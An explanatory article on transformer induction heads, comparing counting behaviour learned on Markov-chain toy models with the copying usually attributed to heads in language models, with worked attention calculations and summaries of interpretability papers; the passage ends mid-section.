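# Counting and copying in induction heads: Markov-chain toy models compared with language models

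## What an induction head does when a token has had several continuations

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It looks up earlier occurrences of the current token (a word or part of a word) and raises the probability of whatever followed them. If a novel has already mentioned the Dursleys, for example, the head raises the probability of the rest of the name when its first fragment appears again. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described these heads in very small transformers. A 2022 follow-up reported them in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

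Some small transformers are trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. In these models, an induction head averages over every earlier occurrence of the current symbol, and so estimates how often each continuation follows it. In most accounts of models trained on ordinary text, the head instead copies a single earlier continuation, often the latest. The two descriptions agree when the current token has had only one continuation, but a common word in a long document has usually had many.

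### Tokens, attention and a circuit of two heads

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words or fragments of words. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer of the network adds to it. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

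Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position a head forms a query vector. Each position up to and including the current one supplies a key vector, and the dot product of query and key gives that position a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of another set of vectors, the values. Positions with equal scores get equal weights, but because of the exponential, the weight of a position that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as large, and the weight of one that scores 5 higher is about 148 times as large. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where the head attends, while a separate set of parameters, the values and output weights, determines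 how attending there affects the prediction.

Induction is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. When token A has been followed by B and then occurs again, the head promotes B. A single head cannot do this without help from earlier layers, because its score for a position depends only on the vectors at that position and the current one, and the vector at B initially contains no information about the A before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds this information by attending one step back from every position and writing the previous token's identity into the vector there. The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current A against this information. It gives its highest score to the position preceded by A, which is the position of B, and its output raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues found that if A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of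 the context and contributes nothing.

What matches, then, is the successor of an earlier A, and every earlier A has a successor.

### One token, four continuations

Suppose A has occurred four times, followed by B, C, B and D in that order, and now appears again. Each of those four successors carries the information that A came before it, so the circuit as described so far does not determine what the head promotes. Researchers have mostly proposed one of three rules.

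| Rule | Weight on the successors B, C, B, D | What the head promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | B 0.50, C 0.25, D 0.25 |
| Latest-occurrence copying | 0, 0, 0, 1 | D |
| Selective copying | most of it on one or a few, according to the words around each A | for instance C, if the second A stood in the most similar surroundings |

It may help to put names to the letters. A hospital report mentions Dr Brown, Dr Chen, Dr Brown again and Dr Diaz, and now the text reads "Dr" once more. A counting head leans towards Brown and keeps the other two in play. A latest-occurrence copier promotes Diaz. If the text now reads "the surgeon, Dr" and the report earlier had "the surgeon, Dr Chen", a selective copier promotes Chen, though Chen is neither the most frequent name nor the most recent. (In a language model the head's output is only one contribution to the logits among many,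 so the figures in the table describe what the head puts in and not the model's final probabilities.)

Counting is clearly the right rule for text generated by a Markov chain, a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The chain's transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current state. Someone who sees the sequence but not the matrix can estimate the row for A by counting the share of A's occurrences that are followed by each state. These shares are the transition frequencies, and for the A above they are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The order of the four observations doesn't matter, since each successor is a draw from the same row, so latest-occurrence copying wastes three of the four. Selective copying doesn't help either, because the words before A don't affect what follows it.

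Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of this sort, mostly with two or three states. Each sequence had a new random matrix, so the models could learn it only from the context. In an accompanying post, they give the example 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2. State 2 has occurred twice before, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so counting gives each a probability of one half. Latest-occurrence copying would give all the probability to 1. The next state was 0, though a single draw is weak evidence. The best possible predictor in their task is a slight variant of counting that adds one to every count before computing shares, so that unseen continuations keep some probability. If A, B, C and D were the only four tokens, this predictor would give B 0.375, C and D 0.25 each, and A 0.125 in the running example.

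The trained models learned a previous-token head in the first layer and, in the second, a head that attends from the current state to every token that directly followed an earlier occurrence of that state. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it predicts from the correct conditional probabilities rather than only copying tokens.

### Which positions match, and how matches combine

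"Exact match" and "statistical" describe different aspects of an induction head. "Exact match" means that the head uses only earlier positions that hold exactly the same token or tokens. It doesn't specify how the head divides its weight when several positions qualify. "Statistical" describes only how the head divides its weight among the positions it uses.

Counting heads in toy models match tokens exactly, as copying heads in language models do. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can count by giving explicit weights for one. In their construction, a position receives attention only if the token before it is identical to the current token. The counting comes from dividing attention equally among the positions that meet this condition.

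*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts accounts of induction heads in language models and in Markov chains. For language models, it describes a circuit of two attention layers that finds a matching pattern and copies the token that followed it. According to the paper, earlier analyses of Markov chains work in the "hard-attention limit", where attention selects exact matches and the prediction reduces to counting. "Hard" here means that inexact matches get no weight, though several exact matches can share the weight. The paper shows that in chains where the next token depends on the last several tokens, the same circuit can also give weight to earlier contexts that only partly match the current one, with more weight for greater overlap.

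A head that matches on the last three tokens has fewer matches to combine than a head that matches only on the last one, and often it has a single match. In the hospital report, "Dr" has four earlier occurrences but "the surgeon, Dr" has one, and with one match, counting and copying give the same prediction. A head that counts over long matches can therefore look like a selective copier on most text. Telling them apart requires cases where the longer string has also had more than one continuation.

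### How "the most recent occurrence" entered the definition

The earliest descriptions leave open how an induction head combines several continuations of the same token. Elhage and colleagues wrote that induction heads "search over the context for previous examples of the present token" and, if they find one, look at the next token and copy it. This wording allows for several previous examples but mentions only one next token, without specifying which example it follows.

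*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic follow-up, describes induction in several ways that are not consistent with one another. Near the start, it describes the circuit as looking for previous instances of the current token and finding "the token that came after it last time", which most readers will take to mean the latest instance. Later, it compares induction to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts from the stored examples most similar to the present case. That is close to selective copying. In its account of the mechanism, the head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. This comparison doesn't favour later positions over earlier ones, so on its own it would give equal scores to all four successors in the running example, which amounts to counting.

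Two results in the 2022 paper come close to measuring this behaviour. In one, a 40-layer model read lines of text that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and the template's number. The colon therefore had many earlier occurrences with different continuations. One head put about 65 percent of its attention on positions that belonged to the correct template, and it often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but followed a different template. This is evidence that the head selects by context, though it comes from a single head on artificial text. The 65 percent figure combines all the correct positions, so it does not show whether the head favoured the latest of them or treated them alike.

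The other is a replication that Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, contributed as a comment. His team took an induction head in a two-layer model and replaced its attention scores with idealised ones, which pointed only to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65 percent of the loss caused by removing the head, and adding two-token matches recovered a further 10 percent. Exact one-token matching therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what the head does. Scherlis reports no separate result for tokens with several earlier occurrences.

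By 2024, some papers had made the most recent occurrence part of the definition of an induction head. In their review of earlier work, Edelman and colleagues describe the heads of 2021 as "retrieving the token that succeeds the most recent occurrence". Their introduction is looser, saying that the circuit looks for "recent occurrence(s)" and boosts the tokens that followed. Both descriptions summarize earlier work and are not experimental results, but the first sharpens the contrast with statistical induction heads, because counting would look like a much smaller step if the original heads had merely copied from "previous examples".

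Theorists had a practical reason to specify recency, since a task needs one right answer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines the "standard induction heads task" as predicting the token that came after the last previous occurrence of the final token. In its example, baebcabebdea, a occurs twice before the final position, followed first by e and then by b, so the correct answer is b. A counting head would split its weight between e and b and fail the task. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) keeps the same definition. The definition does not establish how heads in trained language models behave.

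The claim that language-model heads copy from the latest occurrence began as a description, and the papers that spread it did not test it. Later measurements suggest otherwise. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found induction heads in early layers that spread attention more evenly over two possible successors, and heads in later layers that pick out the right one. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that where heads beat text-matching rules, they usually do not copy from the most recent occurrence.

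### The induction score

The loose wording could persist because the usual test gives the same result under every interpretation of it. Reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder in large models than in small ones, so Olsson and colleagues defined the induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the pattern continued (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens rule out heads that attend to earlier words only because those words would be plausible continuations anyway. A counting head also copies in this sense, from four places at once and at a quarter of full weight from each.

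*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the attention half of the test as a formula. The model receives N = 1,000 tokens and then the same 1,000 again. For a position i in the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the same token lies at i − N, and its successor at i − N + 1. The induction score is the average attention from the one to the other:

I = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

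Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. The score ranges from 0 for a head that never attends to the successor to 1 for a head that always does.

If the 1,000 tokens all differ, every token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence. Counting divides the weight equally among earlier occurrences, latest-occurrence copying gives it all to the most recent one, and a selective copier chooses among them. With only one occurrence, all three put their weight on the same position, so a perfect head of any of the three kinds scores 1.

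Researchers have described the target of the test in incompatible ways, but all the descriptions pick out the same position when a sequence repeats only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, defines the score as attention to the token after the first occurrence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) predicts that a head will attend back to the first "Dursley" from both the second and the third. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the head attends to what followed "a previous occurrence", and in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), it predicts what followed "the previous occurrence". *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses the first-occurrence version and counts every head that scores above 0.3. It finds 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7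 billion parameters, and would find the same number whichever rule the heads followed.

Repeating the same sequence more times does not distinguish between the rules a head might follow. Elhage and colleagues showed their heads a random sequence three times, and Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention to all earlier repeats. A token in the fourth copy has three earlier occurrences, but the same token follows each of them, so every rule yields the same prediction. The averaged score does not separate the rules either, because it is one third both for a head that puts a third of its attention on each of the three successors and for a head that puts all of it on the last.

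"Induction head" has two definitions, which complicates any comparison with toy models. Elhage and colleagues defined it mechanistically, as a particular pair of heads with readable weights in a two-layer attention-only model. Olsson and colleagues defined it by behaviour, and researchers can readily apply only this second definition to large models. A head can satisfy the behavioural definition without containing the two-head circuit. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses another mechanism, in which an earlier head looks up the position of the previous copy of a token and the induction head attends one step beyond it. A head's behaviour on random tokens also may not match its behaviour on prose. One of their heads scores 0.85 on prefix matching, but on a text in English, French and German it tracks the translation of the current sentence.

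The statistical induction heads of Edelman and colleagues meet both definitions, since their attention patterns follow the known circuit and a counting head passes the repeated-token test. For most heads called induction heads in large language models, the only evidence is the repeated-token test, in which no token has two different continuations. The running example would distinguish the two rules, because a head that copies from the latest occurrence puts nearly all its attention on D, while a counting head puts a quarter on each successor. However, both heads would fall below the first-occurrence score's threshold of 0.3 on that sequence, since the counting head puts 0.25 of its attention on the first B and the copying head puts almost none there.

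## How one circuit can count, copy or do something in between

The two-head circuit divides attention among several matches according to a few adjustable settings: how much each matching token raises a position's score, whether distance changes that score, and whether a fixed position, such as the start of the text, absorbs part of the attention. Some values make the circuit count, and others make it copy one continuation. A language model also turns the head's average into probabilities through an exponential, which can make a counting head's predictions resemble copying.

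### A counting head with explicit weights

In the counting construction of Edelman and colleagues, the vector at each position has three blocks, each with one entry per state of the Markov chain. At the start, the first block has a 1 in the entry for the state at that position and zeros elsewhere, and the other two blocks are all zeros.

1. In the first layer, the scores depend only on distance. The position one step back gets a large constant score and every other position gets 0. As the constant grows, the softmax puts all the weight on the previous position, and the head copies the state it finds there into the second block. Each position now carries its own state and the one before it.
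2. The second layer compares the first block at the current position with the second block at every position. Where the two agree, the score is again a large constant, and elsewhere it is 0. As the constant grows, all the weight goes to positions that come directly after an earlier occurrence of the current state. The head writes the average of the states at those positions into the third block.
3. The output layer reads off the third block.

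Suppose the whole sequence in the running example is A B A C A B A D A. The four tokens that follow an A have equal scores, so the third block holds the shares that counting gives, which are 1/2 for B, 1/4 each for C and D, and 0 for A.

These observed shares differ from the best possible estimate when the sequence is short. Edelman and colleagues draw each row of the transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The best estimate of the probability that state j follows state i is then

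(c_ij + α_j) / (N_i + Σα)

Here c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, and N_i is the number of transitions out of i. The α's are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, one per state, and Σα is their sum. When every α is 1, all possible rows are equally likely before any observation. Each transition out of i adds 1 to the parameter of the state that followed, and the formula is the mean of the updated distribution.

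With every α equal to 1, this is the add-one rule, which gives B 3/8, C and D 2/8 each and A 1/8 in the running example. The main disagreement with the construction concerns A, which the construction rules out. The gap closes as observations accumulate. If B, C and D had followed A 200, 100 and 100 times, the formula would give B 201/404, or 0.498, and A only 1/404. (The formula also ignores a little information in the first token of the sequence, and Edelman and colleagues note that this difference becomes negligible with length as well.)

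### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

D'Angelo and colleagues give a more general construction, which covers both the observed shares and the Bayes estimate. Their chains have order k, meaning that the next token depends on the last k tokens. The first layer has k heads, and each copies the token at one fixed distance, from one step back to k steps back. A single head in the second layer then compares the last k tokens of the sequence with the k tokens before each earlier position. The resulting probability of a candidate next token m is

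P(m) = [e^κ/|V| + Σ_M e^β(M) · N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ_M e^β(M) · N_M]

- M is a set of places at which the two contexts agree. With k = 2 there are four possible sets: no agreement, agreement on the most recent token only, on the older token only, or on both. The sums run over all such sets.
- N_M is the number of earlier positions whose context agrees at exactly the places in M, and N_M(m) is the number of those positions that hold m.
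- β(M) is the total score for the agreement. Each place has its own score, β_1 for the most recent token, β_2 for the one before it and so on, and β(M) adds up the scores for the places in M.
- κ is the score of a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. Without such a token, both terms with κ disappear.
- |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The numerator sums the attention weights on positions that hold m, and the denominator sums the weights on all positions. Each additional matching token multiplies a position's weight by e^β, where β is the score for that token. If every β is 3, one matching token gives a weight of about 20, two give about 400 and three give about 8,100.

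A position with no agreement still has a weight of e^0 = 1, so soft attention never removes it completely. For this reason, *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) restricts its proofs to hard and sparse attention. In A B A C A B A D A with k = 1 and no beginning-of-sequence token, four positions match and four do not, and all four non-matching positions hold A. With β = 0, every position has the same weight, so the output is each symbol's frequency among these eight positions, which is 0.50 for A, 0.25 for B, and 0.125 each for C and D. With β = 3, the output is 0.48 for B, 0.24 each for C and D, and 0.05 for A.

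Longer texts need larger scores, because they contain more positions that don't match. With four matches and 1,000 other positions, the matches get about 7 percent of the attention when β is 3 and about 99 percent when β is 10.

At moderate scores, the circuit therefore mixes the frequencies that follow A with the overall frequencies of the symbols. In the nine-symbol example at β = 3, the mixture is about 90 percent frequencies that follow A and 10 percent overall frequencies. D'Angelo and colleagues compare this to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from older language models that blends frequencies for longer and shorter contexts. Jelinek–Mercer fixes the proportions in advance, whereas the transformer's proportions depend on how many matches the sequence contains. The transformer also gives weight to matches on non-adjacent tokens, such as when the token two steps back matches but the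 latest one differs.

The beginning-of-sequence token supplies the α's. D'Angelo and colleagues give it a value vector spread evenly over the vocabulary, so attention to it adds the same amount to every candidate, and they set κ so that it weighs as much as α|V| exact matches. In the limit of large β, the estimator becomes the add-α rule, which is the Bayes formula with equal α's. In the running example with α = 1, the token weighs as much as four matches and takes half the attention, adding 0.125 to each symbol. The other half goes to the observed successors and adds 0.25 to B, so B receives 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, which equals the Bayes estimate.

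The same setting would be useless in a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 1, the beginning-of-sequence token would weigh as much as 50,000 matches, so four observations would barely affect the prediction. With α = 1/50,000, the token would weigh as much as one match, and B's share would fall only from 0.50 to 0.40.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove their result for a simplified two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, in which each head writes to its own block. They report that ordinary two-layer transformers trained on the same kind of data develop similar attention patterns, and leave larger models and natural text to future work.

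### Why sharper attention does not pick the latest match

A very sharp softmax settles on one position only if that position alone has the highest score. In these constructions every exact match has the same score, the sum of all the β's, and every other position scores at least one β lower. Multiplying the scores by a larger and larger number drives the weight of inexact matches towards zero, but the exact matches still have equal scores, so they share the attention evenly and the result is strict counting.

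*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) defines a higher-order induction head as one whose attention is highest at exactly those positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the last k tokens. As the softmax sharpens, the head's attention approaches a uniform distribution over those positions. The paper also shows that stacked layers can match longer contexts without a separate first-layer head for each token. The layers combine stretches of two tokens, then four, then eight, so the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of k.

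If the sequence contains no exact match, attention in the sharp limit goes to whichever positions match best. D'Angelo and colleagues liken this to Katz back-off, an older rule that shortens the context until it has at least one observation.

None of this favors recent matches. Edelman and colleagues set the positional term in the second layer to zero. D'Angelo and colleagues use theirs only to exclude the first few positions, which lack a full preceding context, and to set the score of the beginning-of-sequence token. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, write the second head's score as a match term plus a learned distance term, and in their simplified model the distance term stayed at zero during training on Markov chains.

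Sharpness matters when matches are nearly tied. Suppose two matches have raw scores that differ by 0.01, perhaps because the previous-token head wrote a slightly cleaner copy at one of them. The higher-scoring match gets about 1.1 times the weight of the other at a scale of 10, and about 148 times at a scale of 500. A head with imperfect ties would therefore shift from counting towards copying a single occurrence as its scale grew, and that occurrence could be anywhere in the text.

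### Preferring recent or better-matching occurrences

Latest-occurrence copying requires a term for distance. If the score falls by ln 2, about 0.69, for each occurrence further back, each match has half the weight of the next more recent one. In the running example the successors, from latest to earliest, are D, B, C and B, with relative weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing by their total gives D 0.53, B 0.33 and C 0.13. This is between counting and copying, since the latest successor has just over half the weight and earlier ones still contribute.

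The number of observations an average effectively uses is usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For four successors, this gives 4 if the weights are equal, 1 if one successor has all the weight, and about 2.6 under the halving rule. Under that rule the number never exceeds 3, however many occurrences the text contains, so a head that discounts this quickly cannot estimate frequencies accurately even from a very long document.

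A stronger preference for recent occurrences produces copying. If the score falls by 3 per occurrence, D gets 0.95 of the weight. In practice the distance term counts tokens rather than occurrences, so its effect depends on how far apart the occurrences are. A penalty of 0.01 per token is negligible within a sentence, but over 300 tokens it adds up to 3, enough to favour the nearer of two matches by about 20 to 1.

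Selective copying requires a longer match, which D'Angelo and colleagues' rule allows. Suppose the second A is followed by C and preceded by the same token as the current A, and no other earlier A is preceded by that token. With β_2 = 3, the weight of C rises by a factor of e³, or about 20, while the other three successors keep a weight of 1 each. C's share is then 20.1/23.1, or 0.87. This assumes that β_1 is much larger than β_2, so that positions matching only the older token have negligible weight.

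| Score | B | C | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all matches | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Equal, plus a beginning-of-sequence token with α = 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Weight halves per occurrence back | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Score falls by 3 per occurrence back | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C has one extra matching token, worth 3 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Extra token for C and halving together | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0 |

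The rules behind the first two rows come from Edelman and colleagues and from D'Angelo and colleagues. The exponential bonus for an extra matching token also comes from D'Angelo and colleagues, but the value of 3 is illustrative, as are the distance penalties. The published equations allow a distance term, but the Markov-chain constructions do not use it to favour recent matches. The shares in the last four rows are calculated from the running example, not measured.

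The bonus of 3 is a plausible size. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found heads in a pretrained model that weight a two-token match about ten times as heavily as a one-token match, which corresponds to a bonus of about 2.3. B occurs twice and C once, so C overtakes B when the extra matching token more than doubles C's weight, which takes a bonus above 0.69. A smaller bonus raises C's probability but leaves B ahead.

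### Shares carry no sample size

Softmax attention divides by the total weight, so a counting head's output contains the share of each successor but not the number of observations. If A has occurred once before, followed by B, the output gives B a share of 1. The output is the same if A has occurred 100 times, always followed by B. With four symbols and α = 1, the Bayes estimate of B's probability is 2/5 in the first case and 101/104 in the second. After a single observation, a counting head without a beginning-of-sequence token therefore predicts B as strongly as a copying head does.

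*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that without positional information or causal masking (the rule that positions cannot attend to later ones), attention depends only on the ratio of the tokens. The strings "10" and "1100" therefore receive the same representation. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) reports the same obstacle in models that have to count tokens, and finds that adding a beginning-of-sequence token, which the model does not need to count, overcomes it.

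Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, work out how much of the count such a token preserves. They study a single attention layer that has to count the spaces in a string ending in a boundary token. If the boundary token has γ times the weight of one space, and the string holds n spaces and nothing else, the spaces receive a share of

n / (n + γ)

This share rises with n, so later parts of the model can recover the count from it, but each additional space raises it by less. With γ = 4, the share is 0.20 for one space, 0.50 for four and 0.962 for a hundred, and the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.0004. Shaffy and colleagues prove that a linear readout with finite parameters cannot recover the count exactly. It can do so after rounding, but the parameters must grow with the maximum length. Attention without the softmax division avoids this problem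 because each space adds the same amount to the output. Edelman and colleagues use a simplified model of this kind for part of their theory. On the running example, it would return the raw counts 2, 1 and 1.

Predicting the next token takes less than an exact count. The Bayes formula can also take this form:

estimate = N/(N + Σα) × observed share + Σα/(N + Σα) × prior share

A token's prior share is its α divided by Σα. The first factor is Shaffy and colleagues' expression with γ = Σα, so a beginning-of-sequence token of the right weight gives exactly the dependence on sample size that the best estimate has. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues describe attend to the first token when there is no match. If that token also keeps some weight when there are matches, the head's output grows with the number of matches.

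Shaffy and colleagues show that the count can survive layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length. The boundary token and the counted tokens contribute vectors that point in different directions, and the angle between them preserves the count.

### From shares to probabilities

The constructions described so far treat the head's average as the model's prediction. In a language model, the head only adds this average to the logits, which the final softmax then exponentiates.

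The theoretical papers handle this step differently from a language model. D'Angelo and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the head's output, with no final softmax. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the last step is usually a softmax, but their proofs use a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Edelman and colleagues note in a footnote that their construction outputs probabilities, while training uses logarithms of probabilities. To compensate, they multiply the output by one constant and add another, and they report that this can come close to the best achievable loss.

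Adding b to every logit has no effect after the softmax, so only the multiplier s matters. In the running example, the head adds 0.5s to the logit of B and 0.25s to the logits of C and D. If the logits are otherwise equal, B is e^(0.25s) times as likely as C. Matching the true 2 to 1 ratio requires s ≈ 2.8.

With four symbols, this works well. At s ≈ 2.8 the probabilities are 0.44 for B, 0.22 each for C and D, and 0.11 for A, close to the Bayes estimates of 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. This helps explain why the linear fix succeeds in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, which mostly use two or three states.

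A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens changes the result. Suppose the head is the only component that distinguishes between tokens, so that all tokens other than B, C and D have a logit of zero. At s ≈ 2.8, B is still twice as likely as C, but its probability is less than 0.01 percent because nearly 50,000 other tokens each have a quarter of B's probability. For B to be as likely as all those tokens combined, e^(0.5s) has to reach about 50,000, which requires s ≈ 21.6. B then has a probability of about one half and is e^5.4, or about 220, times as likely as C. C and D have probabilities of about 0.2 percent each, even though together they followed A as often as B did.

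Attention in this example is spread evenly over the four successors, yet the output nearly copies the most frequent one. The exponential also exaggerates small differences. Suppose B was observed 51 times and C 49 times, and the scale is large enough to make B as likely as all tokens other than B and C combined. The output then favours B over C by about 1.5 to 1, although the ratio of their counts is only 1.04 to 1.

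Large values of s are useful for copying repeated text. When a token has always had the same continuation, that continuation has a share of 1, and the head alone needs s ≈ 15.4 to give it a probability of 99 percent among 50,000 tokens. At the same scale in the running example, B is about 47 times as likely as C. A single fixed scale cannot both copy confidently when there is one continuation and give 2-to-1 odds when the counts are 2 to 1, unless something else in the model adjusts the odds.

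Several components could do so. A feed-forward layer after the head could turn shares into approximate logarithms, which would put B ahead of C by 0.69 in the logits regardless of vocabulary size. Other parts of the model also rule out most tokens before the head acts. After "Dr", for instance, a surname is already likely. If only 50 tokens remained plausible, with logits of zero, and all the others were far below, s would need to be about 7.8 for B to be as likely as those 50 combined. B would then be about 7 times as likely as C, instead of 220 times, even though the attention pattern would be the same.

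## What heads learn when trained on Markov chains and formal languages

The two-head circuit can either count or copy, so what a trained head does depends on what lowers the loss on its training data. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups trained small transformers on artificial sequences to see which behaviour emerges. Because they know how each sequence was generated, they can often calculate the best possible predictor and compare the model with it, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

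### A new Markov chain for every sequence

Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They generated each sequence from a new random transition matrix, mostly over two or three states.

The paper scores predictions by their KL divergence from the true transition probabilities. KL divergence is the average log probability lost by predicting with one distribution when another is correct, and it is zero when the two match. In the paper's plots, the two-layer models score nearly as well as the best count-based predictor by the end of training, while the one-layer models never come that close.

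In a calculation for two states, guessing 50–50 every time gives an average divergence of 0.193. A predictor that sees only the latest successor does best by giving it a probability of 2/3, which lowers the divergence to 0.137, less than a third below guessing. Counting ten successors and adding one to each state's count lowers it to 0.039, about four fifths below guessing. A head that put all the probability on the latest successor would do worse than guessing, because the penalty is infinite whenever the other state comes next. A model that scores close to the best predictor must therefore combine many observations.

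The attention maps support the same conclusion. Edelman and colleagues show a map for only one input, but they report that attention in both layers consistently matches their counting construction by the end of training.

### Contexts of two symbols

The same group also trained models on sequences in which the next state depends on the last two. With three heads per layer and sequences of 200 states, the models again come close to the best possible loss. Models with one head per layer do no better than a predictor that counts what followed the last state, ignoring the state before it. In a two-layer model, the first layer has to copy two earlier states into each position, and one head can make only one clean copy.

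Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Language Learning* that depth can replace the extra heads on a harder kind of source. Their sequences come from random probabilistic automata, which move among hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. Each automaton has 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols, and each state allows one to four symbols, all equally likely. The model reads 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, about 382 symbols on average, and is tested on automata that were not in its training data. The last symbol or two may not identify the hidden state, so counting what followed those symbols earlier only approximates the best prediction.

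In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attend to the previous token, so every position receives information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current two tokens. If the input ends in "nh", it attends to every token that came after an earlier "nh". Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. It doesn't appear to favour occurrences that the automaton generated from the same hidden state, as it might if the model had reconstructed the automaton.

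They also used total variation distance to compare the output of a 12-layer transformer with that of simpler predictors. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap.

| Predictor | Distance from the 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
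| 3-gram model (counts what followed the last two symbols) | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch (fits a hidden-state model to the strings) | 0.31 |
| The true language | 0.36 |

The closest predictor is a small trained network that uses three sets of frequencies from the context: those of all symbols, of symbols that followed the last symbol, and of symbols that followed the last two. A two-layer transformer is closer to a model that counts which symbols followed the last one (distance 0.20) than to a model that counts which symbols followed the last two (0.25).

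These distances are weaker evidence for counting than the attention pattern, because they cover only the first 100 symbols of each test sequence. An automaton with eight states and two or three symbols per state allows about 50 two-step paths, so a given two-symbol context appears about twice in that span. With one or two matches, a counting head and a copying head often make the same prediction. The true language is also a demanding comparison this early, because no predictor has seen enough symbols to be close to it.

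Plain counting isn't ideal for this source, because the automaton chooses among its allowed symbols with equal probability. If all four successors in the running example came from one hidden state, the best prediction would give B, C and D the same share, even though B has appeared twice and C and D once each. The learned reweighting can flatten frequencies, which may partly explain why it comes closer to the transformer than the 3-gram model does. The benchmark's accuracy score is even less sensitive to the difference between counting and copying. It accepts any symbol that the language allows at that point, so a head that copied one earlier successor from the same hidden state would always pass.

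Akyürek and colleagues then tested what the models store. They trained probes, small networks that read a model's internal vectors, to recover how often a given symbol had followed the current context, either as a share of the context's occurrences or as a raw count. For contexts of one and two symbols, the shares were much easier to recover from transformers than from recurrent and convolutional networks, which process sequences without ordinary attention. For raw counts, transformers had no meaningful advantage. This would be expected if softmax attention supplies the information, since its output carries shares without the sample size. The probes also recovered whether two positions had the same hidden state more accurately from transformers than from the other architectures. However, probes show only that a model holds information, which it may not use in its predictions.

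### Trained heads that smooth their counts

Longer contexts recur less often, and counts based on exact matches become unreliable when there are few matches. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this case in 2026 with chains over five symbols in which the next symbol depends on the last two. There are 25 possible contexts, so in a sequence of 64 tokens the current context has occurred about two or three times.

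They compared their construction, whose weights were set by hand except for the match scores, with two kinds of trained model. One had the same simplified architecture, and the other was an ordinary two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers. Training ran for a million steps, and the loss included only the prediction after the last token.

The experiments used two kinds of chain. In the independent kind, the 25 rows were drawn separately, so one context holds no information about another, and the add-one rule is the best possible. In the hierarchical kind, rows resemble each other when their contexts end in the same symbol. For example, the rows for "B then A" and "C then A" are both centred on a shared row for A. The shared row counts as much as five observations of the full context, so a predictor that has rarely seen "B then A" can learn a good deal from what followed A in other contexts.

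On independent chains without a beginning-of-sequence token, strict counting does badly on short sequences. The trained models do better by giving some attention to earlier contexts that match only one of the two symbols. These contexts carry no information about the current row, but averaging over them gives every symbol some probability, which acts as a rough pseudo-count. When D'Angelo and colleagues added the token, the trained model attended to it and to exact matches, and its predictions were close to optimal.

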